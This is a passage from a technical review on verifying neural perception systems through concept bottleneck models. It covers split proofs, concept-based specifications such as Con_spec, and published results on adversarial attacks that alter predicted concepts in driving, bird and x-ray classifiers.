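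Proofs about $f$ also establish more when a person supplies the concept values. If a radiologist confirms or corrects every concept that a rule depends on, $g$ no longer matters, and what engineers have proved about $f$ applies to the knee as the radiologist sees it. The third premise then requires the radiologist to be right, which hospitals already have ways of checking.

None of this protects the passengers. For the property they care about, the first premise stands.

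### Which errors break the rule

The third premise is stronger than necessary. The weakest assumption for the braking rule was that $g$ marks at least one of the three concepts as present on every red-light image, so only one of the eight possible concept vectors, (0, 0, 0), breaks the rule. A false red light on an open road can't break it, because the rule doesn't apply to open roads.

So only errors in one direction matter. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a family of driving planners with this feature. Each object places a demand on the car, and the largest demand decides the action, so removing an object leaves the action unchanged as long as the largest remaining demand stays above the action's threshold. The driving model's rule, "brake if any concept is 1", is about the simplest example. But in planners that choose between paths, whether a missed obstacle on the current path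 matters can depend on whether the car also sees a false obstacle beside the alternative path.

Safety engineers already use the direction of errors to set requirements. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system that must detect a road sign. The system confirms a sign once enough images in a series contain a detection, so one miss may not matter. The safety target constrains the probability of a miss per image.

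For a more complicated system, the acceptable errors can be computed. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* for an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. The team sorted each quantity into three ranges, which gives nine possible estimates, and worked out which ones keep the plane on the taxiway, using only a model of the controller and of the plane's movement. When the plane is well to the right and heading further right, the correct estimate and two wrong ones are acceptable, because the controller turns left on all three. When the plane is to the right but roughly parallel to the line, six are acceptable.

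*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a related idea, the *perception contract*. This is a set of outputs wide enough to include what the real perception module produces in at least part of its environment, and narrow enough that the whole system stays safe. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and have used them to prove, for example, that a car stays in its lane.

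The third premise should therefore require $g$ to avoid, on every input in scope, the errors that change the decision for the worse. This is weaker but still a claim about every input, and how much it requires of $g$ depends on how many properties the engineers want. A predictor that always reports a red light satisfies the braking rule, but the car never moves. If the engineers add "if the road is clear, go", $g$ has to be right about all three concepts on a clear road, because only (0, 0, 0) produces "go" there. $g$ may still confuse one hazard with another, which leaves room for the reasoning shortcuts that *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns about.

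### Testing, reusing and replacing the predictor

Nobody has proved that $g$ is correct, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call the corresponding proof for their taxiing network infeasible, because the network is too complex and nobody can accurately model the camera and the weather. But developers can still learn a lot about a network by testing it. If a driving network has only "brake" and "go" as labels, a test can only count wrong actions. With concept labels, developers can count how often $g$ misses red lights at dusk, and separately how often it misses pedestrians. Similarly, a tester who has an image and the plane's true position can check whether the taxiing network's estimate is acceptable under the requirements.

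Some verification methods can use the error rates that such tests produce. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), for instance, combines measured detection probabilities with a model of the rest of the system to bound the probability that the system is safe. The bound is statistical, so it doesn't satisfy someone who wants a proof for every image.

Engineers can also enforce a requirement while the system runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned their requirement into a monitor that flags any sequence of the network's estimates that could lead the plane off the taxiway. Since the monitor has no access to the plane's true position, it has to be stricter than the original requirement. It keeps their model of the system safe, but for both networks they tried, the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the journey gets longer.

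The split also lets some of the verification be reused. Girard-Satabin and colleagues point out that a verified perception component can be used under different traffic laws, so only the reasoning component needs a new proof for each country. If verifying $g$ takes $G$ units of work and verifying a decision layer takes $F$, then covering five countries takes $G + 5F$. Five end-to-end networks would each need their own proof, taking roughly $G$ each time. This saves nothing if verifying $g$ even once is infeasible, but the same arithmetic applies to collecting test data for each concept.

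Replacing $g$ adds little work to the verification of $f$. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, break the proof for a program with a neural component into three lemmas. The program is safe with *any* component that has property $\Phi$; any network with property $\Xi$ yields a component with property $\Phi$; and the actual network has property $\Xi$. The middle lemma is needed because $\Phi$ is stated in quantities like metres, while $\Xi$ is stated in the bare numbers that a network takes in and gives out. If developers replace the network with one that uses the same inputs and outputs, the lemma about the program still holds, and only the last one needs a new proof. A linear layer with 4,695 weights is also near the size that people have handled in general-purpose proof assistants. Daggitt and colleagues report a maximum of a few thousand weights there, while specialised automatic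 tools have handled networks with millions of neurons.

Joint training weakens this advantage. In a jointly trained model, $f$ has adapted to the output patterns of one particular $g$, so replacing $g$ with a predictor that has better concept accuracy may lead to worse decisions. The proof about $f$ still holds after the replacement, but the model may need a new $f$ anyway.

### A sound proof that can fail on a safe system

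If engineers prove that every concept keeps its value throughout some set of images, and that $f$ gives the right output for those values, then the whole model gives the right output on the set. This split proof is sound but not complete.

Take a stretch of video in which a van pulls in front of the car and gradually hides a red traffic light. Let $t$ run from 0 to 1 over the stretch, and suppose the soft concept scores are

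$$g_{\text{red}} = 0.9 - 0.6t, \qquad g_{\text{car}} = 0.3 + 0.6t.$$

At the start only "red light" scores above 0.5, in the middle both concepts do, and at the end only "car in front" does. The car brakes the whole time because the larger of the two scores never falls below 0.6. But the assumption that $g$ scores "red light" above 0.5 throughout is false once $t$ passes $2/3$, so the split proof fails.

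Replacing fixed values with ranges doesn't help. Each score on its own ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, so a proof that uses only these ranges has to allow for both scores being 0.3 at once, when the car would not brake, even though that combination never occurs. The weakest assumption that guarantees braking is that at least one score is above 0.5, and this does hold throughout. But it is a condition on all the outputs of $g$ together, and since $f$ brakes exactly when it holds, proving it is the same task as verifying the whole model.

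The split also creates one proof obligation per concept. For a classifier with 15 species, a direct proof has to show that the chosen species stays ahead of 14 others, while a split proof with 312 concepts has to show that all 312 values hold steady. If each concept passed on 99% of images, independently of the others, all 312 would pass on only about 4%. Failures probably cluster on the same difficult images, so the real figure would be higher. Engineers can also leave out any concept that the decision doesn't depend on.

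How often concepts can change without affecting the decision varies a lot with the task. In *Interpretable but Fragile*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) flipped concepts inside an image generator and compared a bottleneck model's answers before and after. On a dataset of ten easily distinguished classes, flipping five of the 18 concepts changed the answer 0.7% of the time. On bird species, flipping just one of 15 changed it 45% of the time. These flips alter the picture itself, so they aren't errors by $g$, and an ordinary classifier without concepts changed its answer almost as often (43% on the birds). Still, more than half of the bottleneck model's answers on the birds stayed the same, and in those cases a proof that required every concept to stay fixed would have failed even though the decision didn't change.

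A theorem about a related design has the same looseness. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, study a bottleneck model whose decision layer is a probabilistic circuit, a structure that computes the probability of each class from predicted attributes. If the attributes are independent given the image, they show that

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} \;\le\; \sum_{k} \Delta_k,$$

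where $\Delta_k$ is the largest change that an attack of a given size can cause in the predicted probabilities for attribute $k$, averaged over images, and $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ is the same for the final classes. The circuit doesn't appear on the right-hand side, and Chen and Zhao conclude that the model's robustness depends only on the attribute recogniser.

The theorem gives only an upper limit. A decision layer that always names the same class has $\Delta_{\text{model}} = 0$ however fragile the recogniser is, so the choice of decision layer affects robustness. In Chen and Zhao's own results, the classifier became harder to attack when they changed only how the recogniser's and circuit's outputs were combined. The new combination can still classify a no-entry sign correctly when the sign is read as blue instead of red.

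Verifying a model in parts can fail to prove a safe system safe. Verifying the whole model at once avoids this incompleteness, and Manginas and colleagues showed that existing tools accept a network and a logical circuit as one object. For more complex systems such as robots, however, *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) describes end-to-end verification as computationally intractable and recommends assume-guarantee reasoning, which verifies the parts separately and so is also incomplete.

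### The same burden, a smaller one, or one that people can state

The word "relocation" suggests a single outcome, but a bottleneck can affect the burden on $g$ in quite different ways.

The sceptic is correct about some tasks, where the burden of verification stays the same. If a driving model has a single concept, "the car should brake", its decision layer copies the concept to the output, the proof about $f$ is trivial, and $g$ is just the original end-to-end network. Adding two digits is nearly as bad, although its decision layer does real arithmetic. Misreading only one digit always makes the sum wrong, so a proof that the sum is correct must show that both digits were read correctly or that two mistakes cancel out.

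In other cases the burden shrinks. The braking rule excludes one concept vector in eight, and the taxiing controller tolerates several wrong estimates, so $g$ does not have to report every concept correctly. Sharing one predictor among several decision layers also reduces the work. Both reductions depend on which concepts the developers choose and how much error the rule tolerates, so a bottleneck alone does not guarantee them. A developer can work out the rule's tolerance from $f$ alone, before doing any work on $g$.

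A third possibility is that the work on $g$ is no easier but people can now say what it is. "Brake when you should" gives a tester little to go on, whereas "report a red light whenever there is one" is something that annotators can label. It can even become a formula if the images come from a simulator. Write $R(s)$ for the image that the simulator renders from settings $s$, which include whether there is a red light. The requirement is then

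$$\forall s \text{ with a red light}:\quad g_{\text{red}}(R(s)) = 1.$$

Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose this approach. It covers only scenes that the simulator can render, and their small worked example uses black-and-white images in which each obstacle is a single pixel. The formula also makes the proof harder in one respect, because a verifier has to analyze the simulator as well as the network. They leave encoding a realistic simulator to future work.

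## Writing specifications in terms of concepts

If a bottleneck relocates the verification problem, engineers must have been able to state that problem without one. They couldn't state it for an end-to-end driving network, because local robustness covers only small changes to one photograph. If the traffic light moves ten pixels to the left, some pixels change from black to bright red, and the new image falls outside the covered region although it shows a red light just as clearly. Similarly, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a pixel formula for stop signs would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible sign.

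Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that people state safety requirements in terms of objects and their relations in space and time. The strongest argument for a bottleneck is therefore that it supplies symbols, such as "red light", that a formula can contain.

A model doesn't need a bottleneck to have such symbols. Researchers have added them to ordinary image classifiers, and the results show how much a vocabulary of concepts achieves on its own.

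### A language for concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, designed a specification language called Con_spec. Its formulas combine two kinds of statement with "and", "or" and "not". The statement predict(truck) is true of an image if the model classifies the image as a truck. The *strength predicate* wheels > ears is true if the concept "wheels" is more strongly present in the image than the concept "ears". A developer can then write

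$$\text{predict(truck)} \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears},$$

which requires the model to call something a truck only when it looks more like a thing with wheels than a thing with ears.

Strength predicates only compare concepts, so in Con_spec an image "has" a concept if that concept is stronger than every other concept on a list. In practice, the list contains only concepts irrelevant to the image. With this definition, the driving rule becomes "if the image has a red light, brake".

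A formula in this language is true or false only relative to a *concept map* $s$, which gives every image a number for the strength of each concept, and an *input scope* $B$, the set of images under consideration. A model $N$ satisfies a formula $e$ with respect to $s$ and $B$ if $e$ is true of every image in $B$, given $N$'s classifications and the strengths that $s$ assigns. The same model may fail the same formula under a different concept map.

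### From pixels to embeddings

Mangal and colleagues took their concept map from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce vectors of 512 numbers, called embeddings. Training pushes the embeddings of an image and its caption to point in similar directions. To find a direction for "metallic" without labeling any images with concepts, the team wrote dozens of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" and averaged their embeddings. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the image's embedding.

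The model to be checked was a separate classifier, a ResNet-18. Its encoder turns an image into an embedding of 512 numbers, and its head, a single linear layer, turns the embedding into scores for ten classes. Reasoning about this classifier and CLIP's image encoder together would have taken too much computation. Following earlier work, the team instead fitted an affine map (a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $d$) that translates the classifier's embeddings into CLIP's. They chose $M$ and $d$ to minimise the average squared distance between $M\,\text{enc}(x) + d$ and CLIP's embedding of the same image $x$. On test images the fit accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings ($R^2 = 0.786$).

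The strength of a concept $c$ with direction $q_c$ is now

$$s_c(x) = \cos\big(M\,\text{enc}(x) + d,\; q_c\big).$$

Both this formula and the model's classification depend on the image only through $\text{enc}(x)$. Mangal and colleagues prove that such a formula therefore holds for all images in $B$ exactly when it holds for all their embeddings, so a verifier can leave out the encoder.

What remains is a small linear problem. Write $w$ for the embedding. "The model predicts truck" amounts to nine linear inequalities in $w$, one for each competing class. Both sides of wheels > ears contain the same division by the length of the translated embedding, which cancels. If the concept directions have length 1, the predicate fails when

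$$(q_{\text{ears}} - q_{\text{wheels}}) \cdot (Mw + d) \ge 0,$$

which is also linear. A solver looks for a $w$ that satisfies all ten inequalities at once, and finds one or rules it out within seconds.

The input scope also moves into embedding space. Nobody can describe the set of embeddings of all truck photographs, so the team set a minimum and maximum for each of the embedding's 512 numbers, which defines a box. A successful proof covers every image whose embedding lands in the box, and engineers could run the encoder on a new image to check whether it is covered.

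### Results on RIVAL-10

RIVAL-10 contains about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, such as truck, car, cat and deer, with labels for 18 attributes, such as wheels, ears and metallic. The ResNet-18 classified 96.7% of the test images correctly.

To validate the concept map, Mangal and colleagues called an attribute relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70% of that class's training images. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 predicates of the form "relevant > irrelevant", and the ten classes together have 522. A good concept map should make these predicates true of nearly every image in the class. For trucks, they held at consistently high rates, except those involving the concept "text", and the results were similar for the translated embeddings and CLIP's own.

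This test is weaker than it looks because it checks wheels > ears on every truck photograph, whether or not the wheels are visible. The predicate would pass just as easily if the strength of "wheels" measured only how much an image looked like a truck. RIVAL-10 has attribute labels for each image, so a stricter test was possible.

The team then tried to prove, for trucks and cars, the predicates that had held on more than 95% of the training images. With CLIP as the classifier, they found a counterexample to every property, even in the smallest boxes they tried. Those boxes extended a quarter of a standard deviation from the mean in each dimension. For the ResNet-18, they first used boxes that enclosed the embeddings of all images the model assigned to a class, then only those it classified correctly, then 21 smaller groups of images with similar internal activity. The largest possible violation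 shrank at each step. No property failed in three of the 21 boxes, but each of those three contained a single embedding. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

They attribute many of the failures to embeddings in the boxes that no real image produces. A box lets each of the 512 numbers take any value in its range regardless of the others, just as separate ranges for the red-light and car scores allowed a combination that never occurred in the video of the van. The failures therefore don't show that the classifier calls things trucks for bad reasons.

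Con_spec can express rules that require a decision, such as the driving rule "if there is a red light, brake," and rules that check the reasons for a decision, such as "if the model predicts truck, wheels are stronger than ears." Mangal and colleagues report results only for the second kind.

Later work with the same concept directions has moved away from proofs about regions. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, use strength predicates to locate faults and to flag suspicious images at run time. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve the model's prediction for an image when all the others are erased from its embedding. With 300 concepts, a full check for one image could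 require $2^{300}$ combinations. They reduce it to a single run of the model by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it.

### Networks inside the specification

Xie and colleagues took a more direct route. They train a second network $h$, called a *specification network*, to recognise the concept and put it into the formula:

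$$\text{for every image } x:\quad h(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = \text{brake}.$$

The verifier encodes $h$ and $N$ in the same way, with a variable for each unit and an equation for its weighted sum and activation. The solver then looks for an image on which $h$ outputs "yes" and $N$ doesn't brake. This required only light changes to Marabou, an existing verifier.

A specification network can also define which inputs a property covers. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its training images and usually reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. Xie and colleagues required a property to hold only for images that an autoencoder reproduces closely. Counterexamples to this restricted property resembled handwritten digits, while counterexamples to the unrestricted property were mostly noise.

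The experiments used small networks. For traffic signs, the images were 16 by 16 pixels, the classifier had three hidden layers of 12 units, and the specification network had three layers of five. One property to be verified was that whenever the specification network detects a given sign, the classifier outputs that sign. Marabou proved this for every traffic-sign network. For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples to the corresponding property in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

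Xie and colleagues suggest that the low resolution explains the success on traffic signs. But the property covers every possible image, including noise, and two separately trained networks are unlikely to agree on all of them. The reported results don't rule out another explanation, that some specification networks never answered "yes". A tiny network trained to detect one sign among many can be right most of the time by always answering "no", and the property then holds whatever the classifier does. Anyone who proves a rule of this form should also check that its condition is sometimes met.

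*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes specifications that use a generative network to represent real-world changes to images. It also describes a method for verifying networks with smooth activation functions, which earlier work of this kind could not handle. According to the paper, the guarantee is only as good as the generative network in the specification.

### Searching for broken rules

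Engineers who can't prove a concept rule can still look for images that break it. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025), a short position paper, proposes a way to do this for rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". The method freezes a trained classifier and attaches a small linear classifier for each concept to one of its hidden layers. It relies on networks learning concepts like "octagonal" on their own when they learn to recognise signs, so a few labelled examples should be enough to train each concept classifier.

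The rule then has to become a number that an attack can change step by step. Fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, provides several ways to do this. In one, if "red" scores 0.9, "octagonal" 0.8 and "stop sign" 0.3, the rule is broken to the degree $0.9 \times 0.8 \times (1 - 0.3) \approx 0.50$. Standard attack methods can adjust the pixels to increase this number.

An ordinary attack can succeed by making the classifier miss the colour red as well as the stop sign. An attack on the rule that a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign must lower the score for "stop sign" while keeping the scores for "red" and "octagonal" high. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the set of outputs that count as a success is therefore the same size as for an ordinary attack or smaller. They hope that the images found this way will be especially useful for retraining. A smaller set can also be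 harder to reach, and they expect attacks on single concepts to be easier than attacks on the logic. They had planned experiments but not yet run them.

When a rule is broken, either part could be at fault. The classifier may have missed a stop sign, or a concept classifier may have reported "red" for a grey sign. A person has to look at the image to tell which happened.

### What a proof is relative to

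All these methods face the same objection as proofs about a decision layer, because "red light" in the formula means whatever an unverified network reports as a red light. Mangal and colleagues say that their proofs are sound only relative to the concept map. A sceptic can add that the map is another large trained model, so the specification now has the problem that the bottleneck was supposed to solve.

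The dependence is most harmful when the concept values come from the model under test. If a classifier's encoder produces nearly the same embedding for a distant red light as for a dark sky, the braking rule does not apply to that image, and the car drives on without violating the rule. A separate network might have detected the light, but a verifier would then have to examine both networks.

| Approach | Source of the concept values | What a check must examine |
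|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | The model's own concept predictor | The decision layer |
| Con_spec, by Mangal and colleagues | The model's own embedding, translated into CLIP's | The last layer and the affine map |
| Attack on concept rules, by Dankworth and Schwalbe | Small classifiers attached to the model | The whole model and the added classifiers |
| Specification network, by Xie and colleagues | A separate network | Both networks, starting from the pixels |

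The checks that are easiest to run are the ones whose concept values depend most on the model under test. A bottleneck has one advantage over Con_spec and the attached classifiers because its decision layer computes the output from the concept values themselves, whereas an ordinary classifier may ignore the information that others use to detect "red" in it.

Defenders can reply that people can validate the concept map separately, and Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that such a map carries real information. For each image that the ResNet-18 misclassified, they compared the class CLIP assigned to the image directly with the class it assigned to the translated embedding. If the two classes differed, they attributed the error to the classifier's encoder, and otherwise to its head. Of 145 errors, they attributed 61 to the encoder, which a Con_spec proof doesn't examine. They tested the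 method by deliberately damaging parts of the network. After damage to layers throughout the encoder, it attributed 91% of errors to the encoder, and after damage to the head, it attributed 98% to the head. But when they damaged a single block inside the encoder, it wrongly attributed 72% of errors to the head. They also report that their version of CLIP had a robust accuracy of only 14.8% under changes in brightness, which would be a serious weakness in a definition of "red light" that has to work at noon and at dusk.

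Defenders can also make the specification network independent of the model. Xie and colleagues advise training it on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. They suggest that companies could publish such networks and that regulators or testing bodies could supply them as references. One carefully tested network could then be used to check many models.

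To see what this achieves, suppose someone proves the braking rule for all images with a specification network $h$. The car can then fail to brake at a red light only where $h$ misses the light, so

$$\Pr(\text{no braking} \mid \text{red light}) \;\le\; \Pr(h \text{ misses} \mid \text{red light}).$$

If $h$ misses 0.5% of red lights, the car fails to brake at no more than 0.5% of them. This bound holds whether or not the two networks make independent errors, and it requires only a measured error rate for $h$. However, engineers could run the driving network on the same labelled photographs and measure its failures directly. The proof is more useful than this direct test when there is better evidence about $h$ than about the driving network, such as tests on a regulator's private collection of images.

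Training $h$ independently mainly helps to expose mistakes. When the proof fails, the solver returns an image on which the two networks disagree, and a person can see which one is wrong. If $h$ were a copy of the model's own concept predictor, the two networks could never disagree. But independently trained networks disagree on many strange images, so a proof over all inputs is likely to fail for reasons unrelated to traffic.

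The objection may also be too broad, because specifications of physical systems depend on measuring instruments too. Daggitt and colleagues prove that a simulated car with a neural controller never leaves a straight road in a crosswind. One of their assumptions is that the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 units. People accept that such a proof depends on the sensor because engineers can test the sensor and state its error. If engineers could give a similar limit for a concept predictor, proofs about concepts would be just as acceptable.

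Zheng and colleagues recommend writing limits of this kind into the interface between perception and reasoning. A component that detects a pedestrian should also report its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is expected to be reliable, and it should be able to output "unknown". They describe symbolic representations of a scene as boundaries for assurance and warn against treating them as ground truth. A slightly inaccurate position sensor still gives roughly the right position, but a concept predictor can confidently miss a red light in a photograph that looks ordinary to a person, and no one yet knows how to bound that error for every image.

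## Attacks that change the predicted concepts

An attacker can make a concept predictor miss a red light. Someone who knows a network's parameters can calculate how each pixel affects the output, shift every pixel slightly toward the wrong output, and repeat until the output changes. The altered photograph can look the same as the original to a person.

An attacker can target either a concept bottleneck model's decision or the concepts behind it. A *decision attack* changes the final output by changing the concepts. For example, to stop the driving model from braking at a red light, the attacker must push all three concepts down to 0.

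A *concept attack* changes the concepts and leaves the decision as it was. If no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker looks for the pixel change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; D\big(g(x),\, g(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(g(x+\delta)) = f(g(x)),$$

where $D$ measures how much the reported concepts differ. Suppose the car is waiting at a red light behind another car, and an attacker erases "red light" from its concepts. The car stays put because "car in front" is still 1. But its log now contains a false entry, and if the attack continues when the other car drives away, the model has no reason left to brake.

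### Why a proof about the decision does not help

A concept attack must keep the final output unchanged, which means satisfying $f(g(x')) = f(g(x))$. A certificate for the final output guarantees this equality for every image $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so an attacker can change any concept inside that region without changing the decision.

The decision layer determines how freely an attacker can change the predicted concepts without changing the output. The braking rule outputs "brake" for seven of the eight concept vectors, so an attacker can replace a correct report with any of six wrong ones while the car keeps braking. This tolerance makes the rule easier to guarantee, but it also makes false reports harder to notice. Adding two digits is less tolerant, but an attacker can still turn a 3 and a 4 into a 2 and a 5 without changing the sum.

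Dankworth and Schwalbe point out that current attacks aim only at the final class, so testers who rely on them can miss this weakness too. The survey *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) also lists attacks of the kind Sridhar studied, which alter the concept values directly instead of the image. These attacks require access to the model's internals while it runs.

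### Erasing, introducing and confounding concepts

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) describe *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* as the first systematic study of attacks on concept bottleneck models. All their attacks had to leave the final output unchanged. They used the knee x-rays and birds from Koh and colleagues' experiments, and handwritten digits with 12 concepts (one for each digit, one for curved lines and one for straight lines). They drew 500 random images from each test set and skipped those that the model misclassified or whose concepts it got badly wrong, so the results describe images that the model handled reasonably well before the attack.

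They tried three attacks:

- *Erasure* removes a concept that the model reports as present.
- *Introduction* adds concepts that the model reports as absent.
- *Confounding* does both at once.

For erasure, they ran a separate attack on each concept the model reported, so the success rate is the share of concepts that an attacker can remove one at a time, not the share that a single altered image removes together. On the bird and digit datasets, an erasure succeeded if the concept's score fell below 0.5. On the x-rays, where concepts are graded, it had to change the value by more than 2.

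| Model | Digits | Birds | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, attack that ignores the concepts | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Joint training | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential training | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Joint training with the defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid training with the defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

In the jointly trained models, the attacker could erase about two thirds of the concepts without changing the output. Ordinary testing would not find this, because an attack that does not target the concepts hardly changes them (top row).

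The 0.5 threshold exaggerates some of these successes. A concept whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as erased, although the drop would barely change the output of a decision layer that takes soft values. But a radiologist who sees only "present" or "absent" would still get the wrong report. Sinha and colleagues give the example of an attack on an x-ray that raises the value for bone spurs but leaves the arthritis grade unchanged. They warn that a doctor might respond with expensive medicine or even surgery.

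In the introduction attacks, Sinha and colleagues counted false concepts as a percentage of the concepts originally present. For jointly trained models the figure was 33% on the birds and 114% on the digits, and the models kept more than 90% of the original concepts. A digit has only two or three concepts, so 114% means two or three false ones. Most of these must be extra digits, because at most one line concept is missing from any image. A rule allowing exactly one digit would catch these errors. Erasing a single wing colour from a bird is harder to catch, because the remaining concepts can still be consistent with each other.

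The confounding attack did the most damage. Sinha and colleagues compared the concepts reported before and after the attack by dividing the number that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one. On the bird data, the result was 0.20 for joint training and 0.23 for sequential training, so about four in five of the concepts appeared on only one list.

It is unclear how visible these attacks are. Sinha and colleagues limited the change per pixel to 0.2 for the birds, 30 for the digits and 10 for the x-rays, but didn't give a unit. If all three limits are in brightness steps out of 255, the bird attack changes each pixel by less than one step, so rounding the image to whole steps could remove the change. If 0.2 is instead a fraction of the brightness range, a pixel can change by 51 steps, which people could probably see. Doubling the limit for the birds raised the success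 rate of erasure from about 65% to 99%.

### Joint and sequential training

On all three datasets, erasure succeeded more often after joint training. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the final task's influence on the concept values. A concept trained this way is more likely to depend on features that merely correlate with a particular class, and they expect such features to be easier to manipulate.

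The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The gap is 23 points on the digits, but only 10 on the birds and 8 on the x-rays. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with standard deviations of up to 7 points. The order reverses under the confounding attack on x-rays, where concept values moved by an average of 1.06 after sequential training and 0.57 after joint training. The joint bird model was also trained with a weight of only 0.001 on the concept labels, and its concept error was 13%, compared with 7% for the sequential model. These results may not carry over to joint models that are trained with more weight on the labels.

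Sequential training is no solution either, since an attacker could still erase about half of the concepts.

### Training against concept attacks

The defence in the last two rows of the table is a form of adversarial training, which means training a network on attacked examples. For each training image, Sinha and colleagues searched for the small pixel change that most increased the concept error, then trained $g$ to predict the correct concepts for the altered image. In the hybrid version, they trained $g$ alone for the first half of the run, then $g$ and $f$ together at a lower learning rate.

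The defence cut the success rate of erasure attacks to 18% on the digits, 23% on the birds and 1% on the x-rays. Doubling the limit on pixel changes left the x-ray rate at 1%, but multiplying the limit by 2.5 raised the bird rate to 36%. The defence helped less against confounding attacks, where the overlap between the bird concepts predicted before and after the attack was only 0.54.

The defence also made the bird model less accurate. Its species error was 28%, compared with 19% for ordinary joint training and 24% for sequential training. Its concepts are harder to manipulate, but its concept error on unaltered photographs was 18%, more than twice the sequential model's. The loss of accuracy was smaller on the x-rays, where the grading error rose from 0.38 to 0.45 and the concept error fell slightly.

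These success rates come from particular attacks, and a better attack could raise them. Only a certificate could rule that out.

### Decisions can be harder to attack

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about bottlenecks. They studied decision attacks and measured only whether the final class was still correct. On the birds, an ordinary network was more accurate than the sequential bottleneck model on unaltered images and under very weak attacks, but the sequential model was more accurate once the attack could change a pixel by more than 0.001 of the brightness range. At 0.005, a little over one brightness step, it was 10.7 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network and 9.03 points more than the joint model. On the digits, it was 3.67 points more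 accurate than the ordinary network.

Rasheed and colleagues explain this by saying that concepts filter out irrelevant details that an attacker could exploit. They measure vulnerability by how steeply the output changes with the pixels, which depends on the steepness of both $g$ and $f$. They expect a bottleneck to reduce this steepness, but concept labels do not limit how steep $g$ can be. They also argue that knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the output, even for someone who already has the image. That reduction is zero, because the model computes its concepts from the image and they add no information to it.

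Their own experimental design is evidence against compression as the cause. The ordinary network had the same architecture as the bottleneck models, including a layer of 112 numbers for the birds, and differed only in how they trained it. Both designs pass the image through equally few numbers, so any real difference must come from the concept labels or from training in two stages.

The bottleneck models lost their advantage when Rasheed and colleagues repeated the comparison after adversarial training, this time aimed at the final class. The ordinary network beat them by about 9 points on the bird dataset and coped better with attack strengths it had not met in training. The researchers suggest that an ordinary network can adapt any of its features, while a bottleneck model has to keep its features tied to the given concepts. A developer who plans to use adversarial training anyway would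 get a less robust decision from a bottleneck, at least on this dataset.

The evidence for the advantage before adversarial training also comes from a single attack method. Rasheed and colleagues tried two others, but only on adversarially trained models. A network with uninformative gradients can resist an attack that follows them and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

The number of concepts had no steady effect on robustness to attack. On the digits, Rasheed and colleagues gradually added concepts such as "closed loops" and "intersection points". The joint model's accuracy under attack jumped after the fourth addition, then rose and fell as they added more.

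### Reconciling the two results

Zhang and colleagues argue that such findings only appear to conflict, because the researchers measured different things. A model can keep its final answer under attack while its concepts change, so it can do well in Rasheed and colleagues' test and badly in Sinha and colleagues' test. Sinha and colleagues also didn't compare bottleneck models with ordinary networks, which have no named concepts to attack, so their results don't show that a bottleneck makes decisions easier to change.

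Zhang and colleagues' own experiments use images from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent vector) into a picture. Their generator computes a set of concept values along the way, so they could alter a picture by changing either the latent vector or those concepts. They gave the same pictures to an ordinary classifier and to a bottleneck model built on the same image network, and used only pictures on which the two initially agreed. For the bird pictures, a strong gradient attack left this share of the answers unchanged:

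| What the attack alters | Attack strength | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck model was more robust to latent attacks but less robust to concept attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck makes a model less sensitive to general variation in the image but gives attackers a new target.

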